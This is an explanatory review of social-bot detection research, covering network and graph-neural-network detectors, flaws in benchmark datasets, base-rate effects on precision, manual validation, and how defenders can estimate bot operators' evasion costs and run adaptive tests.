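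For each account, they drew a graph of its friends and the friendships among them, leaving out the account itself. They calculated 78 features of this graph, including the clustering coefficient, the sizes of the communities and how central each friend was. A genuine person's friends usually form several overlapping circles, such as family, school and work. A bot that adds strangers will have few links among its friends, while the links among the friends of a bot that adds other bots may form a suspiciously regular pattern.

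A neural network trained on these features reached an AUC of 0.938. It caught 83% of the bots and wrongly flagged 7% of the genuine users. The researchers then left one type of bot out of the training data at a time and tested the network on it. Each bot's quality grade came from the seller's own description.

| Bots left out of training | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.938 | 83% | 7% |
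| Low quality | 0.933 | 92% | 22% |
| Medium quality | 0.954 | 96% | 18% |
| High quality | 0.835 | 55% | 9% |
| Company A | 0.971 | 98% | 26% |
| Company B | 0.817 | 63% | 15% |
| Company C | 0.636 | 52% | 16% |

The detector could barely distinguish Company C's bots from people when it hadn't been trained on any of them. Kolomeets and colleagues suggest that some sellers take more care over their bots' friendships. The companies also sold different products. Company A was an exchange where, the researchers believe, real people perform tasks for money, so many of its "bots" may not have been software. The detector still identified them best, perhaps because its training data included the better bots from the other two companies, which probably came from similar exchanges.

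Six of the 78 features describe account ID numbers rather than links. If VKontakte numbers accounts in the order people create them, the IDs reveal the ages of an account and its friends. Kolomeets and colleagues don't report results without the ID features, so part of the 0.938 may come from account age, which is a profile signal.

The method can sometimes assess an account with a private friends list by finding it in other people's lists. Kolomeets and colleagues recommend using it to trigger checks such as asking a user to solve a puzzle or verify their identity. Such checks suit a detector that flags 7% of real people as bots.

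### Graph neural networks

Many recent detectors use a graph neural network, which learns its own measures of an account's neighbourhood instead of relying on ones that a researcher has chosen. Each account starts with a list of numbers, **h**. One layer of a simple network updates them as

**h**′(*v*) = f( **W₁** **h**(*v*) + **W₂** × average of **h**(*u*) over the neighbours *u* of *v* ),

where training sets the weights **W₁** and **W₂**, and f is a fixed function that lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships. A second layer repeats the process and brings in information from neighbours of neighbours. A final step turns the numbers into a bot score.

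Most of these detectors use more than the network, because their initial inputs usually come from profiles and posts. These inputs might include an account's age, its follower count and a language model's numerical summary of its bio and tweets. The links between accounts determine whose profiles and posts the detector combines.

The simple network above needs such features. If every account started with the same numbers, averaging would leave them unchanged, and all accounts would get the same score whatever their links. To use only the network facet, a designer can start each account with measures such as its number of links and its clustering coefficient, or add up the neighbours' numbers instead of averaging them, which lets the network count links.

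Jo's account shows how links can help a detector and how easily they can mislead it. Suppose each account starts with a suspicion score based on its profile and text, and a layer updates that score by giving half the weight to the account's own score and half to its neighbours' average. Jo starts at 0.60. The 150 interlinked followers average 0.90 and the other 62 average 0.20, so all the followers together average 0.70 and Jo's score rises to 0.65. Now suppose the layer also includes the 1,940 accounts that Jo follows, which are ordinary people with an average of 0.20. The average over all 2,152 neighbours is then 0.25, and Jo's score falls to 0.42.

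Jo's operator chose those 1,940 accounts without needing anyone's consent, and they make up 90% of Jo's neighbours. A detector for a platform with one-way follows should therefore handle followers and followed accounts separately, so that it can learn to weight them differently. It would still struggle to detect a Renren-style Sybil. The Sybils in the largest group had about 155 genuine friends and four Sybil friends each, so their neighbours would look almost exactly like a genuine person's.

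The model can learn to rely less on neighbours when they are misleading, but only if the training data contain bots with misleading neighbours. Weaknesses in its starting features also affect its results. If an operator improves the profiles of all 150 followers, their scores fall, which lowers the neighbour average that had exposed Jo.

To measure what the links add, a defender can train the same detector once with the real links and once with randomly shuffled links, then compare the scores on the same accounts. If the scores barely differ, the detector's performance comes from the profiles and posts, and the expensive network data aren't worth collecting. To test robustness, the defender can vary only the links that a bot operator controls and measure how far recall falls.

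### Links in the age of language models

The best argument for network detection today is that a language model can write a bio and a year of posts in minutes but can't create a friendship by itself. At the Facebook experiment's rate of 30 genuine friends in eight weeks, a bot would need roughly eight months to reach 130, the average for a Facebook user at the time. It might get there sooner as it gained friends in common with its targets, but it would risk being reported with every request.

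That argument is strongest where friendships are mutual and people mostly add those they know. On X, an account can follow anyone, and Jo can reach strangers by replying to their posts without any genuine followers. A defender can restrict the graph to pairs of accounts that follow each other, but some people follow back almost anyone.

A language model can also help indirectly, because a bot that can hold a conversation would presumably get more of its friend requests accepted. The bots in the Facebook experiment posted random snippets from the web, and more than a third of the people they approached still accepted them. The experiments at Renren, Tuenti and Facebook all took place between 2010 and 2012, so current bots may be accepted more often, although people may also have become more suspicious since then.

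Operators can avoid the slow work of building connections by stealing an account that already has friends. SybilRank would give the account the same score as before the theft, and only new links could reveal the change.

How easily a bot can be detected from its links also depends on its purpose. Fake followers don't need real friends, so they can stay in the tight clusters that SybilRank finds easily. A bot that spreads a message through its friends needs real people to accept its friend requests, and each one who does makes it both more influential and harder to detect.

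## Checking whether a high test score will hold on new accounts

Many detectors score well on the accounts their makers tested them on but do badly on others. A test score predicts later performance well only if the test accounts resemble the ones the detector will classify later. Several checks can reveal a misleading score before anyone relies on it, and the quickest takes a few minutes.

### Try a trivial rule

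Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tried shallow decision trees on public collections of Twitter accounts. These are very simple rules that apply at most four checks to an account. On most collections, they performed nearly as well as the best published detector.

| Collection | Most questions asked | Tree's accuracy | Points behind the best detector |
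|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 2 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 98% | 1 |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 92% | 3 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 8 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 5 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 22 |

Hays and colleagues doubt these results mean that bots are easy to spot, because the questions that worked had more to do with how researchers had gathered the accounts than with automation.

The genuine accounts in cresci-2017 had all tweeted the word "earthquake". They came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, in which an automated account replied to people who used the word and asked about their situation. The researchers took a sensible answer as proof that the account was human. A decision tree that checks only whether an account has used the word is therefore right 98% of the time on this dataset, but it would be useless on almost any other dataset.

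In TwiBot-20, the single question that predicts the label so well is whether Twitter had verified the account. The collectors started from well-known users and followed their connections, which brought in many verified accounts. Paid workers then labelled the accounts, and the collectors dropped those on which the workers disagreed too much. Verified accounts skipped this step and were automatically labelled "human", which is partly why verification predicts the label.

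In caverlee-2011, many bots can be identified by their creation date. The researchers set up decoy accounts in December 2009 and collected the spammers that approached them over about eight months. Few of those spammers had existed for more than a month before the project began, probably because Twitter suspended spammers quickly.

Anyone can repeat this check by training a small decision tree on the same inputs as the detector. If the tree scores within a few points of the detector, the next step is to see whether its splitting rules reflect how the accounts were chosen. A large gap does not prove that the data is good. The tree did badly on rtbust-2019, whose bots researchers had picked for suspicious retweet timing, but it might have done much better with timing data, which it lacked.

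Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, object to the comparison. Some of them created cresci-2017 or developed Botometer, so they are defending their own work. They argue that a tree trained on one collection has an unfair advantage over a general-purpose detector on that collection, and that a realistic detector shouldn't use a feature that helped to select or label the accounts. Both points are fair, but Hays and colleagues use the trees to inspect the data and don't recommend them as detectors. The two groups agree that features used to select or label the accounts are misleading.

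### Test on collections the detector has never seen

A detector that has learned how one collection was put together should fail on a collection put together differently. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on one collection at a time, using only profile data (the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists), and tested them on each of the others. In most pairings the forests did no better than guessing. In some they did clearly worse, presumably because one collection had busy bots and quiet people and the other had the reverse.

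The researchers then left out one collection at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots caught and the share of genuine accounts correctly cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The forests scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on held-back accounts from the training collections, but only 0.52 to 0.62 on seven of the ten left-out collections. They scored 0.77 to 0.84 on the other three, but those three shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

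Choosing training collections carefully can help, as Yang and colleagues showed with their profile detector, but adding more collections of the same kind may not. Hays and colleagues found that, for two collections of purchased fake followers, a single question was enough to identify which one a bot came from 97% of the time. One batch of fake followers is therefore only a narrow sample of them for training a detector.

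A stricter version of this test leaves out a whole botnet. In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) named the test after the phrase "leave one botnet out". They gathered more than 1.5 million bots of 20 types and over a million accounts they took to be genuine. Their classifier used 30 features from profiles and posts and no network data. For the main test, they took 500 accounts from each botnet that was large enough, trained the classifier on all but one of these botnets, and measured how many bots it caught in the one left out. They repeated this 100 times for each botnet.

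The classifier was 94.3% accurate when every botnet was represented in training, but it caught an average of 57.5% of the bots from a botnet left out of training. The accuracy figure varies so little between botnets that it may include genuine accounts, which would make the two figures not quite comparable. A related experiment gives a fairer comparison: when the researchers put 256 accounts from the missing botnet back into training, average recall rose from about 58% to 92%.

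The average also doesn't show how much the results varied between botnets. The classifier caught 98% of the accounts in one unseen botnet and about 2% or less in three others. Someone choosing a detector should ask for the result on each botnet, because the next botnet could resemble any of them.

Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022), in *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, used the same method to look for evidence that carries over better to new botnets. They left out features such as name length, which they thought would help detect only particular botnets, and kept 33 measures of behaviour. A neural network using these alone averaged 72% accuracy on unseen botnets, against 50% for guessing. Networks that used only tweet text did worst, and a combined model reached 89%. These results favour behaviour over text as a single source, but the 33 measures include counts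 of hashtags and replies, so a profile-only detector would have less information.

Reubold and colleagues also report that Botometer caught 70% of bots of the types in its training data and 36% of other bots. These figures measure recall, which counts only bots, so they aren't directly comparable with the 72%. The 70% is an average of two very different rates, 94% for known spambots and fake followers and 8% for bots that people had labelled by hand.

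### Ask who made the labels

Feng and colleagues ran the largest comparison of detectors, testing 35 on TwiBot-22, their collection of a million accounts. The table groups the detectors by the evidence they use and gives the best accuracy and best F1 in each group, which may come from different detectors.

| Evidence | Detectors | Best accuracy | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly profile | 6 | 76.5% | 53.4 |
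| Text | 5 | 72.1% | 53.6 |
| Profile and text | 8 | 76.4% | 58.7 |
| Network with profile, text or both | 16 | 79.7% | 57.5 |

The best text detector barely beat a rule that calls every account human. About 70% of the test accounts must be labeled human, because one detector that uses only account names found almost no bots and still classified 70.6% of the accounts correctly.

Feng and colleagues conclude that detectors using the network are generally more effective. The three detectors with the highest accuracy are all graph neural networks, but the one with the highest F1 uses only profiles and text.

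The labels may also have raised the graph detectors' scores. Seven classifiers helped produce the labels. Three used profile metadata, and three were graph neural networks of the same kinds as the three most accurate detectors. If a graph network wrongly labelled an account a bot, a similar network would tend to make the same mistake in the test, and the mistake would be scored as correct.

One of the researchers' checks suggests how much the labels depend on the labelling method. When they left one graph network out of the process, 5.7% of the labels changed, and the number of accounts labelled as bots rose from about 127,000 to 178,000.

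They also tested six detectors against experts' judgements instead of the final labels. The table gives F1 scores for three of them. The profile detector is their version of the one by Yang and colleagues, and GAT and BotRGCN are graph neural networks.

| Labels used for testing | Profile detector | GAT | BotRGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-22's own | 36.6 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Experts, 1,000 accounts | 47.4 | 47.0 | 65.9 |
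| Experts, another 500 TwiBot-22 accounts | 26.0 | 30.5 | 55.5 |

GAT's large lead over the profile detector almost disappeared on the experts' labels, while BotRGCN kept its lead. The classifiers' labels may therefore explain some of the graph detectors' advantage, but probably not all of it. The first set of expert labels isn't fully independent of the classifiers' labels, because the classifiers had trained on most of that set.

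Feng and colleagues removed the graph component from six detectors to find out what the links contributed. BotRGCN's accuracy on TwiBot-22 fell from 79.7% to 75.4%, and its F1 from 57.5 to 41.2. Another graph neural network, RGT, lost only about one point of accuracy. The researchers write that every detector got worse. F1 did fall in all twelve comparisons, but accuracy rose slightly in two. The "graph" features they removed from one detector were follower and following counts, which anyone can get from a profile.

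The comparison supports using network links alongside profiles and text, at least for some detectors. It can't show how well links work alone, because all 16 network detectors also use profiles or text. It doesn't fully isolate profiles either, since one of the six "profile" detectors also uses the bio and another uses some network and content features.

### Look for shortcuts in the text

A detector may also learn a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with automation. In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) deliberately created shortcuts to see how much damage they do. In one test, they trained detectors on bots with cheerful posts and people with negative ones, then tested the detectors on the reverse and on a balanced mixture.

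The table gives the accuracy of a text detector built on the language model RoBERTa.

| Training and test accounts | cresci-2015 | cresci-2017 | TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced test | 96% | 90% | 69% |
| Shortcut in training, balanced test | 78% | 63% | 52% |
| Shortcut in training, reversed in test | 57% | 29% | 5% |

On TwiBot-20, the detector relied almost entirely on the mood of the posts, so it misclassified nearly every account when the moods were swapped. Some detectors also became more confident as they became less accurate, so high confidence doesn't show that a detector is accurate.

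Across all the experiments, which also used topics, emotions and personal values as shortcuts, accuracy fell by a relative 32% on average. Detectors that combined posts with the network lost nearly as much accuracy as text-only detectors. Zheng and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by having a language model rewrite training posts with a different mood or topic. In the worst case, this raised accuracy from 5% to 42%, which is still worse than guessing.

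The experiment was deliberately extreme, with mood matching the label for every training account. Patterns in real collections will usually be weaker, and the researchers found that bots and people in cresci-2017 wrote about much the same topics. The experiment therefore shows how readily detectors use a shortcut, but doesn't measure how often they find one in real data. A defender can check for shortcuts by splitting the test accounts by mood, topic or language and comparing the error rates. If a detector catches cheerful bots but misses angry ones, it has probably learned to rely on mood.

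### Allow for bots being rare

A detector can have the same error rates on new accounts as it had in testing and still give poor results if bots are rare. Twitter claimed that bots made up less than 5% of the users it counted as monetizable, while Elon Musk, who was negotiating to buy the company, said the share was much higher. Suppose 5% of a million accounts are bots, so there are 50,000 bots and 950,000 people. The table applies the error rates of two detectors from Katyal's study to these accounts.

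| | Account-history detector | Content detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.2% | 67.8% |
| False positive rate | 3.4% | 13% |
| Bots flagged | 50,000 × 0.882 = 44,100 | 50,000 × 0.678 = 33,900 |
| People flagged | 950,000 × 0.034 = 32,300 | 950,000 × 0.13 = 123,500 |
| Precision | 44,100 / 76,400 = 58% | 33,900 / 157,400 = 22% |

In Katyal's own test, the account-history detector had a precision of about 95%, because 43% of the test accounts were bots. The detector is the same in both cases, and only the share of bots differs. If *p* is that share, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

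precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

With 1% bots, the account-history detector's precision would drop to 21%.

A platform that automatically suspended every account this detector flagged would suspend 32,300 real people along with 44,100 bots. For 95% of the suspended accounts to be bots at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.24%, one-fourteenth of its current level.

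The flags are more useful for deciding which accounts to check. At a minute each, staff would need about 1,270 hours to review all 76,400 flagged accounts, and more than half would be bots. Reviewing the content detector's flags would take about 2,620 hours and find fewer bots. Asking flagged users to solve a puzzle would take less staff time than either review.

### Check flagged accounts by hand

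Many researchers have used Botometer to count bots without checking the accounts it flagged. Gallwitz and Kreil checked some of these accounts in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) and found almost no bots among them.

One of their cases was a study of vaccine tweets that had counted 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts as bots. They selected every 1,500th flagged account, 132 in all, and could still find 121. Of these, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors, nurses and academics who used their real names. The other five used some automation, for example to post job adverts, but none was spreading vaccine misinformation.

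If the sample is representative, Botometer wrongly flagged about 190,000 people, or about 3.7% of the accounts in the study. That is close to the false positive rate of Katyal's better detector. When hardly any of the accounts examined are bots, a detector with a low false positive rate can still produce a list of "bots" made up almost entirely of people.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study that had classed 9.9% of accounts following German political parties as bots. Using Botometer with the same high threshold 20 months later, they got 52%, and the more common threshold of 0.5 gave 67%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and Botometer gave any such account a score close to the maximum.

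They also argue that counting bots this way is circular, because choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how common bots are. This is true of a raw count, but a researcher who knows the error rates can correct it:

share of bots = (share flagged − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

In the million-account example, the account-history detector flags 7.64% of the accounts. The formula gives (0.0764 − 0.034) / (0.882 − 0.034) = 0.05, the true share of bots. The correction works only if *R* and *F* are right for the accounts being studied, and confirming that requires checking some of those accounts by hand.

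Cresci and colleagues answer that Gallwitz and Kreil used a different definition of a bot. Many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil looked for malicious accounts posing as people and treated some automatic news feeds as human. Cresci and colleagues also object to tests on public figures, whose accounts are often run by media teams. Gallwitz and Kreil had reported that Botometer flagged 47% of members of the US Congress in 2018. Cresci and colleagues add that results from one detector can't justify calling the whole field "fundamentally flawed".

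The last objection is sound, since the critics didn't test detectors that look for coordinated groups. The definition matters less for the vaccine study, because 116 of the 121 accounts showed no automation. Those accounts weren't chosen for being famous either. Even if all 11 missing accounts were bots, only 16 of the 132 would have been automated. A stronger objection is that inspection may miss well-disguised bots, as people recognised only 24% of the newer bots in the experiment Cresci described in 2020. That objection hardly applies to a doctor whose identity the critics had confirmed.

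Despite the dispute, both sides recommend checking flagged accounts by hand. Cresci and colleagues add that several people should label the accounts independently, using a published set of rules. A random sample of 100 flagged accounts is enough for a rough estimate of precision. If 60 are bots, the precision is probably between 50% and 70%, provided the labels are right.

Recall is harder to check this way because missed bots are rare among the human accounts around them. In the million-account example, the account-history detector would miss 5,900 bots among 923,600 unflagged accounts. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts would contain about six missed bots.

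### Tell new bots from evasion

A detector's recall may fall after launch because new bots happen to differ from its training examples, or because operators have changed their bots to evade it. The botnets in *LOBO* are an example of the first cause. They differed from the classifier's training examples, but they existed before the classifier did, so their operators can't have been reacting to it.

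A few labelled examples are often enough for a detector to catch unfamiliar bots. Echeverría and colleagues took a botnet that had been left out of the training data, added some of its accounts, and measured recall on its remaining accounts.

| Missing botnet | No examples | 16 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambots that imitate ordinary users | 1% | 87% | 98% |
| Job-offer spammers | 4% | 95% | 100% |
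| Scam-link spammers | 2% | 26% | 82% |
| Bots caught by decoy accounts | 80% | 80% | 84% |

The bots caught by decoy accounts looked more like genuine users, and examples helped much less with them. Even if repairing the detector works against evasion, the repair may not last, because the operator can change the bots again.

To tell the two apart, a defender can keep dated copies of known bot accounts and score the old and new copies with the same version of the detector. If the new copies score lower, the accounts have changed. Evasion is a more likely explanation if the changes began soon after a wave of suspensions and mostly affect the features the detector relies on.

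A rise in the scores of genuine accounts also suggests that the platform or its users have changed, because a bot operator can't change those accounts. None of this is conclusive, because an operator who replaces the bots with bought accounts will look like the owner of a new botnet. Measuring the effect of evasion before it happens requires a test in which someone deliberately changes the bots.

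## Testing a detector against an operator who knows what it looks at

By treating evasion as a minimum-cost problem, a defender can look for the cheapest change that gets a bot past a detector before an operator finds it. Suppose a bot has features *x*, the detector gives it the score *s*(*x*), and the platform acts on any score above a threshold *t*. The operator wants to

minimise Σ *cᵢ* |*dᵢ*|, subject to *s*(*x* + *d*) ≤ *t* and the bot still doing its job,

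where *dᵢ* is the change to feature *i* and *cᵢ* is the cost of changing it by one unit. The lowest total is the bot's *evasion cost*. It includes money, time and lost effect, so the defender has to put a price on lost posts or followers before adding them up.

### A bot three points over the threshold

Here is an invented detector that adds up three features. A bot is three points over the threshold.

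| Feature | Points removed per unit of change | Cost per unit | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | $10 | $5 |
| Second | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| Third | 0.5 | $4 | $8 |

The first feature has the most weight, but changing the second is the cheapest way to lower the score. A three-unit change costs $6 and lowers the score by three points. The same reduction would cost $15 using the first feature and $24 using the third.

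Suppose the second feature can move only two units. The operator spends $4 on it to remove two points, then $5 on the first feature to remove the last point, for a total of $9. The bot's job may impose a limit like this, as it does on Jo Harbour's posting rate.

The defender can also raise the operator's cost by giving the cheap second feature less weight. If that weight were halved and the bot still started three points over the threshold, changing the feature by two units would still cost $4 but remove only one point. Removing the other two points through the first feature would cost $10, raising the total from $9 to $14. But the detector may then catch fewer of the bots that make no effort to hide.

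Real detectors are harder to analyse. A random forest's score may stay the same through several small changes, then jump when one crosses a tree's cut-off. Features also depend on one another. Jin and Liao (2025), in *Prevention Is Better than Cure*, calculated that 15.4% of the people whom bots followed in a large Twitter dataset followed them back. At that rate, Jo would have to follow about 650 more accounts to gain 100 genuine followers. Jo's ratio of followers to accounts followed would rise only from 0.11 to 0.12, while the number of accounts Jo follows, which BotometerLite treats as suspicious, would reach about 2,590.

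The cost per bot also depends on how many bots the operator runs. Software that costs $1,000 adds $100 to the cost of each bot in a botnet of ten, but only 10 cents in a botnet of 10,000.

### The spammers that older detectors missed

Yang, Harkreader and Gu investigated whether Twitter spammers had adapted to published detectors in *Die Free or Live Hard?* (2011), and extended the work in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (2013). They collected 485,721 accounts by repeatedly picking 20 random users and adding all the accounts that followed them or that they followed. They took the 40 most recent tweets from each account, about 14.4 million in all.

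They counted an account as a spammer only if it posted links to malicious or phishing sites. To find such links, they used a Google blacklist and opened pages in a virtual machine to see whether the pages tampered with its files. In 2,933 accounts, more than 10% of the tweets contained such a link. They checked these accounts by hand and kept 2,060. This definition doesn't require automation, and they acknowledge that some of the accounts may have been hijacked. The results therefore apply to bots only as far as bots behave like these spammers.

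They then rebuilt four published detectors and tested them on the 2,060 spammers and 20,000 accounts with no known malicious links. With the best choice of classifier, the strongest detector caught 78% of the spammers. The weakest result was 61%. The three detectors tested in the 2011 version caught between 51% and 73%.

The missed spammers had more followers than spammers in general and a more ordinary ratio of accounts followed to followers. On both measures, they looked more like the whole collection than like the other spammers. They had also posted far more tweets. One account posted famous quotations between its scam links, and another kept rewording the same invitation to a site that stole email addresses.

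Yang, Harkreader and Gu conclude that spammers were changing their accounts to evade detection. The examples and a thriving market in followers make this plausible, but the comparison alone does not prove it. A detector that uses follower counts will tend to miss spammers with many followers, whether they bought those followers to evade it or had them all along. Copies of the same accounts from before and after the detectors came into use would be better evidence.

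The researchers' detector combined eight existing features with ten new ones. With a random forest, the new features raised recall from 73.7% to 84.8% and cut the false positive rate from 1.3% to 0.4%. But spammers at the time had no reason to disguise features that nobody had yet published, so the test can't show how well the new features would work once operators knew about them.

A second test, on 3,500 random accounts, was closer to real use. The detector flagged 70, of which 37 posted spam and 25 were suspicious advertisers. The researchers counted both groups as correct, which gives a precision of 89%. Counting only the 37 that posted spam would give 53%.

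### Rating features by how hard they are to fake

The same study defines the robustness of a feature *F* as

*R*(*F*) = *C*(*F*) − *P*(*F*),

where *C* is what a spammer pays to evade the feature and *P* is the profit from the spam that gets through. A feature is robust if evading it costs much more than it earns.

For example, take the ratio of accounts followed to followers. A spammer who wants to follow *N* accounts and keep the ratio below *T* needs *N*/*T* followers, so

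*R* = (*N*/*T*) × price of a follower − *N* × profit from each account followed.

To follow 2,000 accounts with a limit of two, the spammer needs 1,000 followers.

Yang, Harkreader and Gu write that they rated 24 features and found 16 low, four medium and four high, but their table lists 25, with 15 low, six medium and four high.

| Kind of feature | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Numbers of followers, accounts followed and posts | Two ratios of followers to accounts followed | Account age |
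| Text | Shares of posts with links, different links, hashtags or replies; similar posts; duplicates; spam words | None | None |
| Network and neighbours | Number of mutual follows; average followers and average posts of the accounts followed | Share of follows that are returned | Clustering coefficient; betweenness; accounts followed divided by their median follower count |
| Timing | Posting rate; following rate | None | None |
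| Posting through an unregistered program | None | Share of posts sent this way, how many of those contain links, and how similar they are | None |

*Betweenness* measures how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. It tends to be high for a spammer who follows many unrelated strangers, because the spammer's account connects them.

One of the highly rated features shows how a small change in definition, here from an average to a median, can make a feature harder to fake. Suppose a spammer follows 1,000 accounts with 100 followers each. Following one celebrity with a million followers raises the average to about 1,100, but the median stays at 100. To move the median, the spammer has to make about half of the accounts it follows popular ones, which leaves much less room for following potential victims.

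This reasoning depends on spammers finding victims by following them. Jo reaches strangers by replying to their posts, so following a thousand celebrities would hardly hinder the campaign at all. A feature's robustness therefore depends on what the bot is used for, and a defender should rate features separately for spammers, fake followers and political bots.

The high rating for account age also looks generous now that marketplaces have offered accounts by the thousand. The researchers recognised that spammers could buy old accounts but thought this would be very expensive, citing a bid of $1,550 for an account with about 1,390 followers.

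All the text features rate low, but they are simple counts, and a language model that reads the posts might be harder to evade. The ratings are judgements, because nobody had measured spammers' profits. The researchers say filling in real numbers would need further work.

Robust features don't necessarily work best today. The researchers ranked the 18 features in their detector by three measures of usefulness. The share of posts with links ranked between second and fourth on all three, despite its low robustness. The feature that uses the median ranked 16th or 17th. A defender who keeps only the features that most improve accuracy may therefore discard those that would best withstand an adaptive operator.

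Another weakness of rating each feature separately is that an operator only has to fake enough features to bring the total score below the threshold, as the three-feature example shows. Adding a feature that is nearly impossible to fake won't help much if easy changes to other features can offset its effect on the score.

### What fake accounts cost now

Most platforms text a code to check that a new account has a real phone number. Vendors sell these verifications to people who want many accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

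| Platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

Prices also vary by country, averaging $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, probably because of demand from political campaigns. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an operator can register an account in one country and use it in another.

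When the researchers tried to buy verification for US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, a ten-cent verification would cost 48 cents per working account at the lower success rate and 11 cents at the higher one. That price covers only an empty account, without a believable profile, followers or the software to run it.

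Engagement is even cheaper. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) describes an experiment in which engagement was bought on seven platforms in autumn 2025. According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, the experimenters paid about €252 for more than 100,000 units of engagement, or about a quarter of a cent per unit, delivered by more than 30,000 fake accounts. If followers cost the same as the average unit, the spammer in the ratio example could buy the 1,000 needed for about €2.50.

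Prices vary widely around averages like this, though. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which €10 bought about 90,000 views or 200 comments, so a comment cost about 450 times as much as a view.

Four weeks after the purchases in the NATO experiment, X had removed 82% of the fake accounts and Instagram 22%. At X's rate, an operator with 1,000 accounts would lose 820, and verifying their replacements at ten cents each would cost $82. At that price, the operator may prefer replacing accounts to disguising them.

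Suppose a disguise would reduce removals over four weeks from 82% to 20%, leaving the operator with 62 fewer accounts to replace out of every 100. That would save about 6 cents per account if a replacement costs 10 cents, and $12.40 if it costs $20. Spending $5 to disguise an account would therefore make sense for the expensive one but not the cheap one. For cheap accounts, a defender should therefore measure how much each bot does before it is removed, as well as how many bots the detector eventually catches.

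### How to run an adaptive test

An adaptive test measures how a detector's recall falls as operators put more effort into disguising their bots. The defender can run it on stored copies of accounts so that no real users encounter the altered bots.

1. Decide what the operator knows. At a minimum, test an operator who knows which facet the detector uses and one who can also see the scores.
2. Define the bot's job and the least it must achieve. For Jo, this might be 30 posts a day about the port deal.
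3. List what the operator can change, how far, and at what cost. Use market prices where they exist, and estimate the working time and lost posts for everything else.
4. Set aside some bots that the detector has never seen, and alter only the facet it uses. Change the account's record and then recalculate all the features, because adding 300 posts also changes the posting rate.
5. Discard any altered bot that no longer does its job. A bot that stops posting might get a very human score, but it hasn't evaded anything useful.
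6. Set the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of genuine accounts, such as 1%, and measure recall at several levels of spending.
7. Retrain the detector on some of the altered bots, reset the threshold, and let the operator adapt to the new version. Measure recall on different bots from those used for retraining, and repeat until the results settle.

A test must alter the facet that the detector uses. Katyal's profile detector kept its AUC when the bots' text changed because it never used the text. The test should also hold the false positive rate constant, because a retrained detector could otherwise appear to recover just by flagging more people.

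The table gives invented results at a false positive rate of 1%. In each column, the operator has adapted to that version of the detector.

| Operator's spending per bot | Original detector | After one retraining | After three retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| $1 | 35% | 62% | 55% |
| $5 | 10% | 40% | 31% |
| $20 | 5% | 14% | 11% |

An ordinary test would report only the 80%. Against an operator who spends $1 per bot, the original detector would catch 35%. Retraining it once recovers over half of that loss, but the detector loses some of the gain as the operator finds better disguises. The last column is the safest estimate of the detector's performance over time.

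Whether $5 is enough to deter operators depends on how much each bot is worth to them. A spammer who makes $3 from each bot would give up or look for a cheaper method, while a government trying to influence an election might pay.

Small differences in such a table mean little unless the test is large. Testing 500 altered bots instead of 100 reduces the margin of error on a recall of 55% from about ±10 percentage points to about ±4.

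The test can also make a detector look safer than it is. It measures the effort needed for the easiest disguise the testers found, and a real operator may find an easier one. Defenders should therefore have people who didn't build the detector play the operator, and treat the effort they need to evade it as an upper limit on what a real operator would need.

### Simulated arms races

In 2019, Cresci and colleagues automated the operator's side of such tests. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the most successful candidates, to explore how bots' sequences of actions might develop. Jin and Liao report that the resulting bots could evade a behaviour-based detector. Such simulations can give defenders examples of a disguise before operators start using it.

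Jin and Liao's own simulation started each bot as a new account on a virtual version of Twitter built from the real accounts in TwiBot-22. A program learned to gain influence for the bot without getting it caught. Every ten steps, a detector scored the bot and removed it if the score was above 0.5. The survival rate was 99.7% against a random forest with 145 features and 85.9% against BotRGCN, the graph neural network in Feng and colleagues' comparison.

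Both detectors were already weak on ordinary accounts in TwiBot-22. The random forest had an F1 score of only 50.1, and BotRGCN's results imply that it missed about half of the bots without any new attempt to evade it. To find out how much of a survival rate is due to evasion, a tester therefore has to put bots that don't adapt through the same series of checks.

The simulation also favoured the operator. The program had access to each bot's score, which real operators usually don't have, and the bots learned from experience while the detector stayed fixed. The results are therefore closer to the first column of the invented table than to the last. They also don't show how well a single-facet detector would do, because the random forest used profile and network features and BotRGCN used text as well.

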